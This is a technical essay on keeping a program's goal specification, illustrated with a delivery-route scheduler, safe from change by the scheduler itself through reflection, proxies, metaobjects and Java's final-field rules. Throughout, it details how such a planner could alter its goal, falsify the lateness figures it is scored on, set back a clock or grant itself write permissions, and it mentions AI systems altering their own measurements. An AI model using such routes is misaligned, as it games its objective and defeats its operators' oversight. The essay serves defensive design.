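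Those public operations must include one that shows the specification's text and none that replaces it. If the specification has no operation that shows its text, the launcher can supply one, because it owns the specification and may read its private fields. The launcher could create a go-between that reads those fields on request and returns their contents. The scheduler wouldn't own the go-between, so it couldn't open it.

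That works for plain text, but a goal specification might also hold a list of terms, such as minutes late and fuel, each an object with its own weight. If the go-between returned that list, it would give the scheduler the live objects, and the scheduler could set the weight on lateness to zero without directly changing the specification.

*Handles* (Arnaud, Ducasse and Denker, 2013) describes a similar leak. Alice gives Bob access to a document through a go-between that she can switch off. Bob uses the go-between to get a sub-document, which refers back to the main document. After Alice switches the go-between off, Bob can still reach the main document through the sub-document. To prevent this, a programmer would have to wrap every object that Bob might discover.

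### Read-only references that spread

Earlier, in *Read-Only Execution for Dynamic Languages* (2010), Arnaud, Denker and colleagues had the system do this wrapping automatically. They used it mainly for assertions, which are checks a programmer inserts to confirm that a program is in the expected state. An assertion should never change what it checks, but most languages don't prevent it from doing so.

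Their dynamic read-only reference is a "handle" that stands in for an object. The handle appears to the program to be the object itself, but it uses rewritten versions of the object's methods. These raise an error instead of storing anything in a field. When they read a field, they return what they find as another read-only reference, so the protection spreads to each object as the program reaches it.

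The paper illustrates this with a program that has a read-only reference to a year group of students. The program calls an operation that goes through the students and graduates those with good enough grades. As it runs, the references it gets to the list and to each student are also read-only. The program can check a student's grades, because that only requires reading, but it stops with an error when it tries to record a diploma for a student who passes.

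Classes get the same protection, so a program can't use a read-only reference to an object to add or remove methods in its class. A scheduler with a read-only reference to its evaluator could look at the list of terms and their weights, but it couldn't change the weights or the method that adds them up. It could still create new objects and work on those, because nothing else in the program refers to them yet.

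Arnaud and colleagues had to build this into Pharo's virtual machine, because a program could have used Smalltalk's reflection to alter a handle made of ordinary objects. The change slowed every program, even those that didn't use handles. Calling a trivial method a million times took 8.22% longer than on the standard machine, and 16.30% longer through a read-only reference. Creating objects took 30.96% longer.

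The 2013 version added less overhead when no handles were in use, at 5.45% and 7.36% on two test programs. Arnaud and colleagues also measured references that their creator can cancel, which spread in the same way. These slowed a search through DNA text by 8.8%, a simulation of planets by 71%, and a program that built more than 1.7 million separate tree structures by 205%, though they called the last two tests extreme cases. They also had to check individually that about 150 built-in operations of the virtual machine gave no access to the object behind a handle.

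The protection blocks harmless writes, such as storing the result of a long calculation for later use, and the 2010 design had no way to stop it from spreading. More importantly for protecting a goal, it applies only to a particular reference to an object, so any program with an ordinary reference to the same object can still change it. According to the 2010 paper, a malicious developer could still obtain unprotected references, and the design is good infrastructure for security but not a complete solution.

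### Checking before the program runs

Birka and Ernst had already developed a similar protection for Java in *A Practical Type System and Language for Reference Immutability* (2004), where the compiler does most of the checking. Their language, Javari, adds the keyword "readonly". A program can't use a read-only reference to change an object or anything reachable from it.

One example is a set of whole numbers that keeps its members in an array. The set has an operation that returns the array so that other code can look at it. In Java, that code could put a duplicate into the array, and the set would report the wrong size. The usual remedy is to return a copy. In Javari, the programmer marks the returned array "readonly" instead, and the compiler rejects any code that would use the returned reference to change the array. The set itself can still change the array, and other code will see the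 new contents.

The compiler enforces this with a few rules. It won't let a program assign a read-only reference to an ordinary variable, which would remove the protection. Anything the program reads from a field through a read-only reference is also read-only. The program can call only methods declared read-only through the reference, and the compiler checks that those methods change nothing. If a programmer uses a special cast to override the type, Javari inserts checks that stop any forbidden change when the program runs.

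Javari also lets a programmer declare a field "mutable", which exempts it from the protection. This solves the problem of storing calculated results, but code with only a read-only reference could then change a goal kept in such a field.

Birka and Ernst tried Javari on more than 160,000 lines of code, including its own compiler. They wrote some of this code from scratch and added the new keywords to existing Java for the rest. They found the language easy to use, and it detected errors in well-tested code. This is good evidence that programmers can work under such rules, but weaker evidence about code designed to get around them.

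Javari depends on Java's static types, which tell the compiler what sort of object each variable can hold. Smalltalk and similar languages lack static types. A conference talk, *Enforcing Object-based Access in Newspeak* (2015), argued that access control based on static types can also have problems when a program uses reflection or loads new code while running. Newspeak, a dynamically typed language, therefore checks access each time a program looks up a method. A scheduler that downloads new planners would need such checks, or a compiler that examines each planner before it runs.

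### A copy, a live reference and a read-only view

Suppose the launcher can give the scheduler its goal specification in any of these forms. In the morning the rule is "score = minus total minutes late", so plan A scores -10 and plan B scores -25. At noon the delivery company amends the rule to count lateness at hospitals three times. All of plan A's lateness is at a hospital and none of plan B's is, so A's score drops to -30 while B's stays at -25, and the planner switches to B.

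The scheduler can edit a copy made in the morning without affecting the real goal, but after noon the copy is out of date. If a dispatcher then asks why the van is following plan B, the scheduler will cite an old rule under which plan A should have won. The copy also has to include every part of the specification. If the launcher copies the specification but not its list of terms, the copy and the original share that list, and the scheduler can change the real weights by editing its copy.

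With a live reference, the scheduler's explanation would be right. But the company needs to edit the rule at noon, and if the specification includes an operation for that, the scheduler can call it too.

A read-only view also shows the current rule, but trying to delete "minus" through it causes an error. The company can still make its amendment through its own, ordinary reference. In Maes's terms, the view keeps half of the causal connection, because changes to the goal appear in the view but the scheduler can't use the view to make them.

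The scheduler needs a read-only view only if someone may amend the goal; otherwise, a complete copy is simpler. If it gets a view, the launcher must also make sure that the scheduler never gets an ordinary reference to the specification or any of its parts. Checking this means looking at the whole program. For example, if the scheduler created the specification, it already has an ordinary reference, and giving it a read-only view later doesn't take that away.

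The scheduler could also replace the specification instead of editing it. Birka and Ernst stress that "readonly" protects an object but not the variable that refers to it, while Java's keyword "final" fixes only the variable. If the planner finds its goal through a read-only variable that isn't final, the scheduler can write a new specification without "minus" and point the variable at that. Declaring the variable final as well would stop ordinary code from doing this, but if the variable belongs to the scheduler, Teruel's rule lets the scheduler change it by reflection. The reference to the goal therefore has to be in the evaluator, and the scheduler must not own the evaluator either.

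## What must be held fixed for a goal to stay the same?

Suppose the launcher has taken all of these precautions, so that the text "score = minus total minutes late" will not change. That text does nothing until the evaluator runs it, and intercession can change what happens then.

### The same text with a different result

MOPLITE, a small formal language in Teruel's thesis, shows where such a change can get in. It consists of rules that each take an imaginary machine from one state to the next. It leaves out structural reflection, so a running program can't add or rewrite methods. But every object has a metaobject that can handle reads and writes of the object's variables, as well as messages the object receives or sends.

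An object's metaobject determines what happens when the object reads one of its variables. If the object has only the default metaobject, the machine performs GET, a built-in operation that returns the stored value. If a program has given the object a custom metaobject, the machine sends that metaobject a message containing the variable's name and uses the reply as the variable's value.

Suppose each delivery plan is an object with a variable "minutes late", which holds 10 for plan A and 25 for plan B. The scheduler gives each plan a custom metaobject that answers every request to read "minutes late" with 0. Then:

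1. The evaluator asks plan A how late it is.
2. Plan A runs its usual method, which reads the variable "minutes late".
3. The machine finds a custom metaobject and sends it the variable's name.
4. The metaobject returns 0, and plan A passes this on to the evaluator.
5. The evaluator applies its unchanged rule and gets a score of 0.

Plan B also scores 0, so the plans tie. If the planner keeps whichever of two tied plans it found first, the customers may wait an extra 15 minutes because of the search order. The goal specification, the evaluator's code and the planner's code are unchanged. Even the plans still contain the numbers 10 and 25.

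An inspector could easily miss this. *Reifying the Reflectogram* (Papoulias, Denker and colleagues, 2015) describes an object whose variable reads a programmer has redirected to keep the object synchronized with a database. A debugging tool that needs only the stored value bypasses the redirection by reading the variable directly through the virtual machine. A dispatcher who used such a tool on plan A would see 10 while the evaluator went on receiving 0. To find the fault, the dispatcher would have to read the variable both ways and compare the results. Even that check would hold only for the moment, since many systems let a program switch such redirection on and off as it runs.

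The other three operations are just as useful for changing a goal. A metaobject that handles writing could store 0 whenever the scheduler tried to record a delay. If the scheduler then restored the default metaobject, both ways of reading would return the same wrong number. A metaobject that handles incoming messages could answer requests for a score without running the evaluator, and one that handles outgoing messages could send the planner's requests to a different object.

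Teruel wanted custom metaobjects for ordinary programming work. One example in the thesis prints every message an object receives, and another times them. A third raises an error whenever an object tries to change one of its variables. The launcher could attach this third metaobject to the goal specification, which would be protected until somebody replaced the metaobject.

### The parts of a working goal

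Five things have to stay the same for the van to follow the right plan. The table gives an example of a change to each. With no changes, plan A scores -10 and plan B scores -25, so the planner picks A.

| Part | Example of a change | Score of A | Score of B | Plan picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal specification | The scheduler deletes "minus" | 10 | 25 | B |
| Evaluator | Its code returns 0 without using the specification | 0 | 0 | Either |
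| Names the evaluator depends on | "Minus" no longer flips the sign of a number | 10 | 25 | B |
| Records the evaluator reads | Reading "minutes late" gives 0 for plan B | -10 | 0 | B |
| Planner's use of the score | The planner keeps the lowest score | -10 | -25 | B |

In the last row every score is correct, so no check on the evaluator would find anything wrong.

The names are the hardest part to list completely. The specification uses "minus" and "total", but the result also depends on how the language looks up a name, calls a procedure and stores a number. *Objects, Reflection, and Open Languages* (Foote, 1992) describes SuperEgo, an experimental language meant to open up 17 such aspects of itself, each as a separate object that a running program could change. They included the handling of variables, the memory that holds objects and the scheduling of work. Changing any of them could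 affect a score; for instance, a program that could change the scheduling could keep the evaluator from ever running.

Someone or something also has to record the number of minutes late, perhaps using a clock and a table of travel times. A scheduler that could set the clock back would get a better score without interfering with the evaluator. Some AI systems have similarly altered the measurements people used to judge them.

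Only part of the planner must be held fixed. It must still keep the plan with the highest score, but the way it searches can change, since that is where the useful improvements are. This leaves a gap, because a planner that never proposes plan A will pick B even if its goal, scores and comparison are all right. Most people would call that a bad search rather than a changed goal, but the customers wait as long as they would if the goal had changed.

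### Where the tower ends

A metaobject in MOPLITE is also an object, so it has its own metaobject, which has another, and so on without end. Smith's language 3-LISP is built on the same idea. An interpreter runs the scheduler, but that interpreter is also a 3-LISP program, so a second interpreter runs it, and a third runs the second.

If the scheduler could reach every level of an endless tower, no goal in it would be safe. Suppose the launcher stops the scheduler from changing the interpreter that runs it, at level 1. The scheduler could still change the level 2 interpreter so that it runs level 1's code for "minus" differently. Level 1's code would be unchanged, but the scores would be 10 and 25 again. Freezing level 2 as well would leave the same problem at level 3, and so on up the tower.

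No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, and 3-LISP doesn't require it. At any moment, a program has done something unusual at only a finite number of levels. Above the highest of these, all the interpreters behave in the standard way, so one ordinary program outside the tower can do the work of all of them. This program creates each new level when the scheduler first reaches it. The scheduler can always reach a higher level, but it has no way to change the program that creates the levels.

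MOPLITE stops its chain in a similar way. The machine creates a default metaobject only when a program requests one, because it would otherwise need infinite memory, as Teruel notes. A default metaobject's methods simply call built-in operations, known as primitives, such as GET. A programmer can't write a call to a primitive, and no program can change what a primitive does.

These designers needed a fixed level just to get programs to run. Papoulias and colleagues show what can happen without one. In their example, a programmer wants to count the messages that an object receives. The programmer's code intercepts each message and sends the same object another one to increase the counter. That message is counted too, so the code runs again and never stops. They solve this by turning off the interception while the code updates the counter. MOPLITE avoids similar loops by using a primitive where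 an ordinary message would start the process again.

A fixed level alone doesn't protect a goal. In the example with the two plans, GET would have returned 10 for plan A, but the machine used the custom metaobject and never called GET. The fixed level does provide a place for a check that the scheduler can't reinterpret. SETMO, the primitive that replaces an object's metaobject, would be a natural place for one. In basic MOPLITE it accepts any object, but a designer could make it reject the evaluator.

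### How much can stay open?

The simplest policy is to allow no intercession, as in Java's core reflection. This protects every part of the goal from reinterpretation, but it also rules out tools that trace or time messages. Foote distinguishes "mutable" languages, in which a program can redefine existing parts, from "extensible" ones, in which it can only add new parts. An extensible language would let the scheduler introduce a new kind of search without redefining "minus".

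Teruel's ownership rule is more selective. It would stop the scheduler from replacing the metaobjects of the evaluator and the goal specification, which belong to the launcher. But the scheduler owns the plans it creates, and the evaluator gets its numbers from those plans, so the trick with "minutes late" would still work.

To prevent this, the evaluator has to rely less on the plans. It could get only the order of customer visits from each plan and calculate the lateness from travel times that the launcher owns. A plan with a custom metaobject could still return one order to the evaluator and a different one to the van, so the evaluator should copy the order once, as plain text, and the van should follow that copy.

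A designer can also restrict whether custom code runs before an operation, after it or in place of it, which is one of the controls that Papoulias and colleagues collect from earlier work. Allowing code to run before or after an operation, but never in place of it, seems to suit a tool that only keeps a log. That restriction isn't enough to protect a goal, because code that runs just before a read can set the stored number to 0, and the read will then correctly return 0.

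Another approach is to prevent intercession on existing objects. Mostinckx, Van Cutsem and colleagues (2008), in *Mirror-based reflection in AmbientTalk*, separate two kinds of mirror. An explicit mirror is for tools such as object inspectors, and the interpreter ignores it. The interpreter does use an object's implicit mirror, which therefore determines how the object behaves. If the scheduler wrote an explicit mirror that gave plan A's lateness as 0, any tool using that mirror would show 0, but the evaluator would still get 10. An object with a custom implicit mirror is called a mirage, and a program can supply that mirror only when it creates the object. So the scheduler could create new plans that behave strangely, but it couldn't turn an existing plan into a mirage.

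JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, ended up with a similar restriction. *Catch-all proposal based on proxies* (Van Cutsem, 2009) objected to a rival idea for adding intercession to the language because it would let anyone with a reference to an object take control of the object's behavior. Under Van Cutsem's proposal, a program could only create a new object, a proxy, that stood in front of the old one. Existing references to the old object would work as before. A proxy for plan A therefore can't affect the evaluator unless somebody gives the evaluator the proxy in place of the plan.

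In the scheduler's case somebody probably will, because the planner passes the plans to the evaluator. The important question is then how far a proxy can differ from the object it stands for.

### Proxies that can't misreport frozen properties

*On the design of the ECMAScript Reflection API* (Van Cutsem and Miller, 2012) describes the design in detail (ECMAScript is the official name for standard JavaScript). A proxy has a target object behind it and a handler object that contains the programmer's custom code. The handler can intercept 15 operations, including reading, setting or deleting a property (JavaScript's word for a field) and calling a function. If the handler has no code for an operation, the proxy passes the operation to the target.

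JavaScript also lets a program freeze an object. After that, no code can add properties, delete them, change their values or unfreeze the object. Other code can rely on this, for example by reading a value once and remembering it. Proxies risked making that unsafe, because a handler could return 10 for a frozen property on one read and 0 on the next.

The first version of the design, from 2010, dealt with this by never letting a proxy appear to be frozen. This proved too restrictive because programmers wanted proxies that could imitate browser objects, some of which have properties that can't change. In the 2012 version a proxy may have a frozen target, but the language checks the results the handler returns against that target.

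Suppose plan A is a frozen object whose "minutes late" is 10, and the scheduler wraps it in a proxy with a handler that always returns 0. The check goes like this:

1. The evaluator reads "minutes late" from the proxy.
2. The proxy runs the handler's code for reading, which returns 0.
3. Before passing this on, the proxy looks up "minutes late" on the target and finds that it is a fixed value.
4. It compares the two numbers. Since 0 isn't 10, the proxy raises an error and the evaluator never receives the 0.

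Van Cutsem goes through a case like this in a blog post, *frozen proxies*, where the frozen value is 0 and the handler returns 1. Similar checks cover other operations. The proxy raises an error if the handler reports deleting a property that can't be deleted, or lists a new property for an object that can't gain any.

All of this depends on the proxy getting a true answer when it looks at its target. But the target may itself be a proxy, with a handler of its own. Van Cutsem and Miller sketch an informal proof that this causes no trouble:

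- A program must already have a target before it can create a proxy for it. So a chain of proxies can't form a loop, and it must end at an ordinary object.
- The language itself guarantees that an ordinary frozen object doesn't change. A proxy directly in front of one therefore checks its handler against reliable facts.
- If a proxy can't misreport what is fixed about its target, then another proxy placed in front of it also has reliable facts to check against. By repeating this step, one reaches the end of a chain of any length.

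The guarantee covers JavaScript's own rules about an object, namely that certain properties won't change and that no new ones will appear. *Trustworthy Proxies* (Van Cutsem and Miller, 2013) presents the design as a way for code to use a proxy without trusting it. The design became the basis of proxies in the sixth edition of the JavaScript standard.

The proxy design also keeps some operations out of the handler's reach, including the test of whether two references lead to the same object. A proxy always counts as a different object from its target. The design deliberately omits a general test for whether an object is a proxy, since proxies are supposed to work as substitutes. But a program can keep a list of the objects it has created and check others against it.

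This is the best answer to the worry that intercession makes every fixed text meaningless. The scheduler may intercept the reading of "minutes late" to log or time it, but it can't change the number. The handler can't redefine "minus" for numbers either, because arithmetic on numbers isn't among the 15 operations. So a language can allow a lot of intercession and still prevent it from changing some facts.

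For the scheduler's goal, though, several holes remain:

- *Freezing is shallow.* It fixes an object's own properties but not the contents of the objects they refer to. As with copying, the launcher has to include every part of the goal specification.
- *Some properties are calculated.* JavaScript lets a programmer define a property by a function that runs at each reading. If "minutes late" is one of these, freezing the plan fixes the function but not the number it returns.
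- *Missing properties are open.* A frozen object can inherit a property from another object that isn't frozen, so the proxy lets a handler return any value for a property the target doesn't have. If the evaluator looks for an optional "hospital bonus", the handler can supply one.
- *Calls have no fixed answer.* The checks concern properties. If the evaluator is a function and the planner gets a proxy for it, the handler can return any score it likes.

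The launcher can close the last hole by storing the scoring function as a property of a frozen object, because a proxy for that object has to return the real function.

The scheduler could also get around the check without a proxy. It could create a new plan with the same route as plan B, record its lateness as 0, freeze it and give it to the evaluator. The recorded lateness will never change, but it was wrong from the start. The launcher could prevent this by creating the plans itself and having the evaluator accept only objects on its own list. This works because the scheduler can't interfere with the test for whether two objects are the same.

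Finally, the handler's code runs each time somebody reads the property, so code that never finishes would block the evaluator. The check ensures that the evaluator gets either the right number or no number.

### When are two goals the same?

So far "the same goal" has meant that the scheduler would pick the same plans for the same reasons. Two obvious ways to make this more exact are to require that the text stays the same or that the behaviour does.

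A goal's text is easy to compare, one character at a time. But keeping the text fixed is too weak a standard, because it misses changes like the altered rule for "minus". It is also too strict. If a programmer changes the specification to "score = zero minus total minutes late", the text is different, but every plan gets the same score as before.

Behaviour seems a better standard, because the customers care about when the van arrives, not how the rule is worded. Programmers, too, usually treat two procedures as interchangeable if they always give the same results. A compiler relies on this when it replaces a slow calculation with a fast one.

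Reflection can let a program distinguish between expressions that have the same value. In *The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial* (1998), Mitchell Wand studied a very small language with a simple form of reflection, the fexpr. A fexpr is a procedure that receives the text of its argument rather than the argument's value. An ordinary procedure receives 4 whether its argument is written "2 + 2" or "4", but a fexpr can tell the two apart, for instance by counting the symbols.

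Two pieces of program are "contextually equivalent" if replacing one with the other never changes the result of any larger program. Wand proved that in his language this holds only when the two have the same text, apart from the names of their local variables, which is the sense in which the theory is trivial. If the texts differ in any other way, someone can write a larger program that reads the text and gives a different result for each.

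The same thing could happen with the scheduler, because it reads its own goal. Its planner might count the words in the goal specification and search only half the map if there are more than five. The original specification has five words and the version with "zero" has six. Both give every plan the same score, yet the van could take a different route after the swap.

This line would be strange to write, and Wand's theorem shows only that somebody could write it, not that any real program contains such a line. Because somebody could, one can't judge a replacement evaluator by its scores without also knowing what reads its text. The launcher could restore some of the lost freedom by controlling where that text goes. If only the part that prints explanations for the dispatcher can read the goal, and nothing it produces gets back to the planner, the two versions will lead to the same routes.

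Comparing behaviour has another difficulty, even without reflection. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Giving the same scores as the original evaluator is one such property.

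No test can determine, for every new evaluator, whether it behaves like the original. For any program P, we can write an evaluator that first runs P, ignores the result, and then scores the plan in the original way. This evaluator gives the right scores if P eventually stops, and no scores if P runs forever. A perfect test would therefore reveal whether P stops, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

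Rice's theorem rules out a general test but allows many limited ones. If every evaluator must be a weighted sum, a program can compare two of them by comparing their weights. A test can also reject cases that are too hard to decide. Comparing texts is an extreme version of this, because it rejects every rewrite, including harmless ones.

Trying every case is rarely practical. A van with 20 customers can visit them in about 2.4 billion billion orders. At a million orders a second, comparing two evaluators on all of them would take roughly 77,000 years.

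It also isn't obvious which behaviour should count. If the evaluator doubles every score, plans A and B get -20 and -50, but the planner still picks A. All the choices stay the same, so it would be odd to say the goal had changed.

Suppose the evaluator squares the minutes late before applying the minus sign. Plans A and B then score -100 and -625, so the planner still chooses A. Squaring never changes the choice between two plans whose lateness is certain. But traffic is uncertain, so suppose the planner compares average scores. One plan has an even chance of being on time or 30 minutes late, and another is sure to be 16 minutes late. Under the original rule the averages are -15 and -16, and the planner chooses the first plan. With squaring they are -450 and -256, and it chooses the second. Someone who tested the two rules only on days with predictable traffic would have concluded that the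 goal was the same.

People want to preserve behaviour, but text is much easier to check. The launcher can preserve behaviour by fixing enough text. If the specification, the evaluator and the code behind every name they use are all unchanged, down to a level that the scheduler can't alter, then the same records must produce the same score, and nobody needs a general test of behaviour. However, the scheduler then can't make its evaluator faster, even with a harmless rewrite.

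Neither standard can apply to the planner's search. Improving the search changes its text and is meant to change what the van does, by finding plans with better scores than the old search could find.

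## How well have such restrictions held in languages in use?

Fixing a goal by fixing its text only works if the language keeps that text fixed. Java has a keyword for this purpose. A field declared "final" gets its value once, normally while the program is constructing the object, and the compiler rejects any later assignment. A programmer who stores "score = minus total minutes late" in a final field would expect it to stay there. Yet from JDK 5 in 2004 until JDK 26 in March 2026, a program could overwrite most final fields by reflection without even causing a warning. (The JDK, or Java Development Kit, contains Java's compiler, libraries and virtual machine.)

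### An exception for stored objects

*JEP 500* (Pressler and Buckley, 2025), the proposal behind the change in JDK 26, traces the problem to serialization. A serialization library turns objects into bytes that a program can store or send, and later rebuilds the objects from those bytes. Java's built-in version skips the constructor, the code that normally sets up a new object, and puts the saved values straight into the fields, including the final ones. Other libraries needed to do the same, so JDK 5 changed reflection to let them.

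The new power let any code, not only serialization libraries, use reflection to lift the protection on a final field and change its value repeatedly, even after the object had been rebuilt. Pressler and Buckley now call this "a poor choice". Relatively little code overwrites final fields, but because any code could, nobody could rely on a final field to keep its value. This also slowed programs down, because a virtual machine can work out an expression once and reuse the result only if the values in it are certain not to change.

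In *Java 26 Warns of Deep Reflection*, Parlog gives some reasons why Java's developers made exceptions like this. Usually a feature seemed to need one and was important enough to get it. Looking for an alternative takes time, and it's hard to hold back a feature that already works. Method handles, which now let a library rebuild an object without overwriting its fields afterwards, were only added in Java 7. Parlog, who works for Java's owner, Oracle, also thinks people realized only recently that the separate exceptions add up to one larger problem.

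Java's developers have closed the gap in stages:

| Release | Change |
|---|---|
| JDK 5 | Reflection can overwrite final fields |
| JDK 15 | Reflection can't overwrite them in hidden classes, a new kind of class that frameworks generate at run time |
| JDK 16 | Reflection can't overwrite them in records, a new kind of class for fixed data |
| JDK 17 | Java blocks most reflection on the JDK's own internal classes |
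| JDK 24 | Java's developers start removing the methods of an internal class, Unsafe, that can overwrite final fields |
| JDK 26 | Overwriting a final field by reflection causes a warning by default |

Hidden classes and records were easy places to start because no existing program could depend on overwriting their fields. Since JDK 16, the scheduler's designer could therefore have protected the goal from reflection by keeping it in a record, with the rule stored as a String. This protection is shallow, like freezing in JavaScript, and the evaluator's reference to the record must also be protected from change.

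### The conditions for a permitted write

JEP 500 extends the protection to ordinary classes. It relies on modules, which are named groups of Java packages. A module can "open" a package to another module, which then may use reflection on everything in the package, including private fields. Under the new rules, code may overwrite a final field by reflection only if all of these are true:

1. A program has already used reflection to lift the normal access check on the field.
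2. The field's package is open to the module whose code is doing the writing.
3. Whoever started the program gave that module permission to change final fields.

The last two conditions are new. Suppose the launcher keeps the goal specification in a module called "goals" and the scheduler's code in one called "planning". For the scheduler to read the specification's private fields, "goals" has to open its package to "planning". Before JDK 26, that also let the scheduler overwrite the final fields. Under the new rule, the scheduler needs separate permission to do so. Once Java enforces this rule, opening a package will let the scheduler read every field in it but not write to the final ones.

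The permission belongs to the module that does the writing. Pressler and Buckley describe a case where one module lifts the check on a field and passes the resulting reflection object to a second module. The second module still can't write to the field unless it meets the other two conditions itself. This differs from the object-capability model, where any code that holds a reference may use it.

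A library can't give itself permission either. The person who starts the application grants it, usually on the command line. If a module opens a package while the program is running, the package's final fields stay protected unless that module or the one containing the package had permission from the start. But Java also accepts the permission from an environment variable, a file of start-up options or a setting inside the packaged application. If the scheduler could edit any of these, it could give itself permission for its next run.

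### A warning for now

Java doesn't yet enforce these conditions by default. When code breaks them, the result depends on a start-up option with four settings. "Allow" lets the write happen silently. "Warn", the default in JDK 26, also lets it happen, but prints a warning the first time code in a given module does it. "Debug" prints a warning every time, and the chain of calls that led to the write. "Deny" stops the write with an error.

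With the default setting, the scheduler could still delete "minus" from a rule in an ordinary final field, and Java would at most print a warning. Inside Java's *Quality Outreach Heads-up* explains that an application without modules gets only one such warning. If a harmless library had already overwritten a final field, Java would print no warning when the scheduler changed its goal.

The delivery company could choose "deny" today, and Oracle's *Preparing for final Field Mutation Restrictions* recommends testing programs with it. A library that still needs to overwrite final fields can get permission separately. But if the application doesn't use modules, that permission covers the whole application, including the scheduler.

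JDK 27, which Oracle released on 15 September 2026, didn't change this. None of the nine main new features that InfoQ (2026) lists concerns writing to final fields. On 26 November, Foojay's *Finally final* (2026) still described "warn" as the current default and "deny" as the future one. JDK 28 is due in March 2027, and by late November InfoQ's *JDK 28 Content* hadn't covered any feature that would block these writes by default.

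Buckley's (2026) slides, also titled *JEP 500*, set out three phases but give no release number for the later two. Java will first warn about writes to final fields, then deny them by default, and finally ignore the option that lets people choose. Java's developers used the same plan to close off the JDK's internal classes, starting with JDK 9 in 2017, denying access by default from JDK 16 in 2021, and finishing with JDK 17 later that year. If final fields take as long, Java will start denying these writes by default in about 2029.

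A stricter kind of field may arrive sooner. Dan Smith (2025), in *JEP draft*, proposes a mark that a compiler can put on a field so that the virtual machine checks that the constructor sets it before anything can read it. If the field is also final, reflection can't change it afterwards. According to InfoQ, JDK 28 will include this as a preview feature, which users have to switch on. It will also preview value objects, whose fields are all final and, under Smith's draft, all carry this mark. The draft makes no exception for Java's built-in serialization, which won't handle a value object unless its class is a record or provides a substitute for the object.

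### Serialization and native code

JEP 500 keeps an exception for serialization, though a narrower one than in JDK 5. A library can use the ReflectionFactory interface to get special code from the JDK that fills in an object's fields, including final ones, without any permission at start-up. This works only for classes declared Serializable. Pressler and Buckley present this as a compromise. The virtual machine has to allow for changes to final fields in those classes, but it can treat final fields as constant in all other classes, which are the vast majority.

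The scheduler's designer can keep the goal specification out of this exception by not declaring its class Serializable. This also helps guard against tampering. Suppose the constructor rejects any rule that doesn't contain "minus". If the launcher saves the specification overnight and somebody edits the file, a library that skips the constructor will rebuild the altered goal without that check. According to Foojay, attackers exploited this weakness for a decade.

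Foojay also reports that the developers of Tentackle, a framework for business applications, redesigned its serializer so that it no longer writes to final fields and doesn't need the exception. The JDK already avoids such writes for Java's own unmodifiable lists by rebuilding them through their constructors. So at least some tools that seemed to need the power in JDK 5 can work without it.

Native code, which is written in a language such as C and runs directly on the processor, is harder to control. It exchanges data with Java through the Java Native Interface (JNI). In *RFR*, a message from the code review for JEP 500, Bateman (2025) notes that JNI has never checked whether native code may access a field. JEP 500 doesn't block writes from native code. It only adds log messages and warnings, which appear if somebody switches them on. Holmes (2025), in another *RFR* message, quotes Bateman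 as saying that a fatal error would be better but that a warning was acceptable to begin with.

If native code writes to a final field, Java no longer guarantees what happens next. The program might crash or corrupt its memory. It might also keep using the old value in some places, because the virtual machine had treated the field as constant. Pressler and Buckley say that a later release may make JNI's writing functions do nothing when the field is final. For now, the main protection is a separate restriction on running native code at all, and that also only warns by default. The methods of Unsafe that are still available can overwrite final fields too, and JEP 500 adds no warnings for them.

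### Integrity by default

JEP 500 is part of a wider policy that Java's developers call integrity by default. Under this policy, Java's guarantees about programs should hold unless the people responsible for an application decide otherwise. Inside Java lists several other powers the policy now covers, including access to a module's internals, calls to native code, and agents, which are tools that can alter a program's code while it runs. Most of these powers will eventually require an option at start-up.

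The policy leaves the decision to the people who develop or run the application, because they benefit from these powers and suffer the consequences. The developers of a testing library may have a good reason to overwrite final fields, but they won't have to deal with a van that takes the wrong route.

Pressler and Buckley chose to have the start-up option name the modules that may change fields. They considered naming the modules whose fields others may change, but preferred the first design because it shows which code needs fixing. That suits their aim of getting libraries to stop making such changes, but it is less convenient for protecting one goal. A company that wants to be sure the goal specification is protected has to check which packages are open to each module with permission.

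### Ten years of attacks on Java

JEP 500 deals with libraries that break a rule for convenience. Java also has a long history with code written to break its rules. For years, web browsers downloaded small Java programs, called applets, from websites and ran them. Java was supposed to keep applets in a sandbox, where they could do little more than display content and connect to the site they came from.

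A component called the Security Manager controlled this. When code tried to do something sensitive, such as open a file, Java checked the chain of callers that had led to the request and refused if any of them lacked permission. A trusted class could mark a request as privileged, in which case Java didn't check the callers before that class. The Security Manager was a Java object, and Java kept the reference to it in a private field. The sandbox therefore depended on keeping untrusted code away from that field, much as the scheduler's goal depends on a field the scheduler mustn't change.

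For *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 publicly available exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Of these, 64 targeted Oracle's version of Java, 22 IBM's and one Apple's. The flaws with an entry in the standard public catalogue dated from 2003 to 2013. They removed the exploits they couldn't get to work and merged those that did the same thing, which left 61.

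These 61 relied heavily on nine weaknesses. One was unauthorized use of restricted classes, the internal parts of Java that applications aren't supposed to reach. Another was the "confused deputy", trusted code whose authority an attacker misuses. Confused deputies were a particular problem when combined with methods whose behaviour depends on what calls them. Some of these methods skip a permission check if their immediate caller is trusted, even when an untrusted program caused the call.

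Holzinger and colleagues sort all the attacks into three categories:

- *Single-step attacks* reach their goal in one step.
- *Restricted-class attacks* go through Java's internal classes.
- *Information-hiding attacks* get around the rules that keep private fields and methods private.

The Java sandbox couldn't work without information hiding, though it isn't usually thought of as a security feature. The study describes reflection as one of a few features that "conceptually work against the security model". Java's own trusted classes used reflection, so a mistake in one of them could give an applet powers it otherwise lacked.

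Fixes often dealt with one flaw and left its cause in place. In some cases, attackers only had to replace the fixed flaw with a similar one from elsewhere to get an exploit working again. One exploit for a version of Java 7 still worked, with minor changes, on a much later version of Java 8. Meanwhile, Java's developers kept adding to the list of packages that untrusted code couldn't use, from four in the first release of Java 7 to eight in an update soon afterwards and 47 in the version of Java 8 that was current in 2016.

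The study covers only published attacks, so it can't show how often the sandbox failed. Of the 87 exploits, 52 came from one research company, Security Explorations, so the proportions partly reflect what that company looked for. Criminals also used Java, which was their main way into computers in 2013 and 2014 according to Fraunhofer IEM (2016), a German research institute that took part in the study.

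### The end of the Security Manager

Mullan (2021) announced in *JEP 411* that Java would eventually remove the Security Manager. JDK 24 permanently disabled it in 2025, so programs can no longer switch it on. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley explain that it hadn't been the main way of securing Java on users' computers for many years, that people rarely used it on servers, and that it took a lot of work to maintain. According to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*, a future release will remove its remaining interface.

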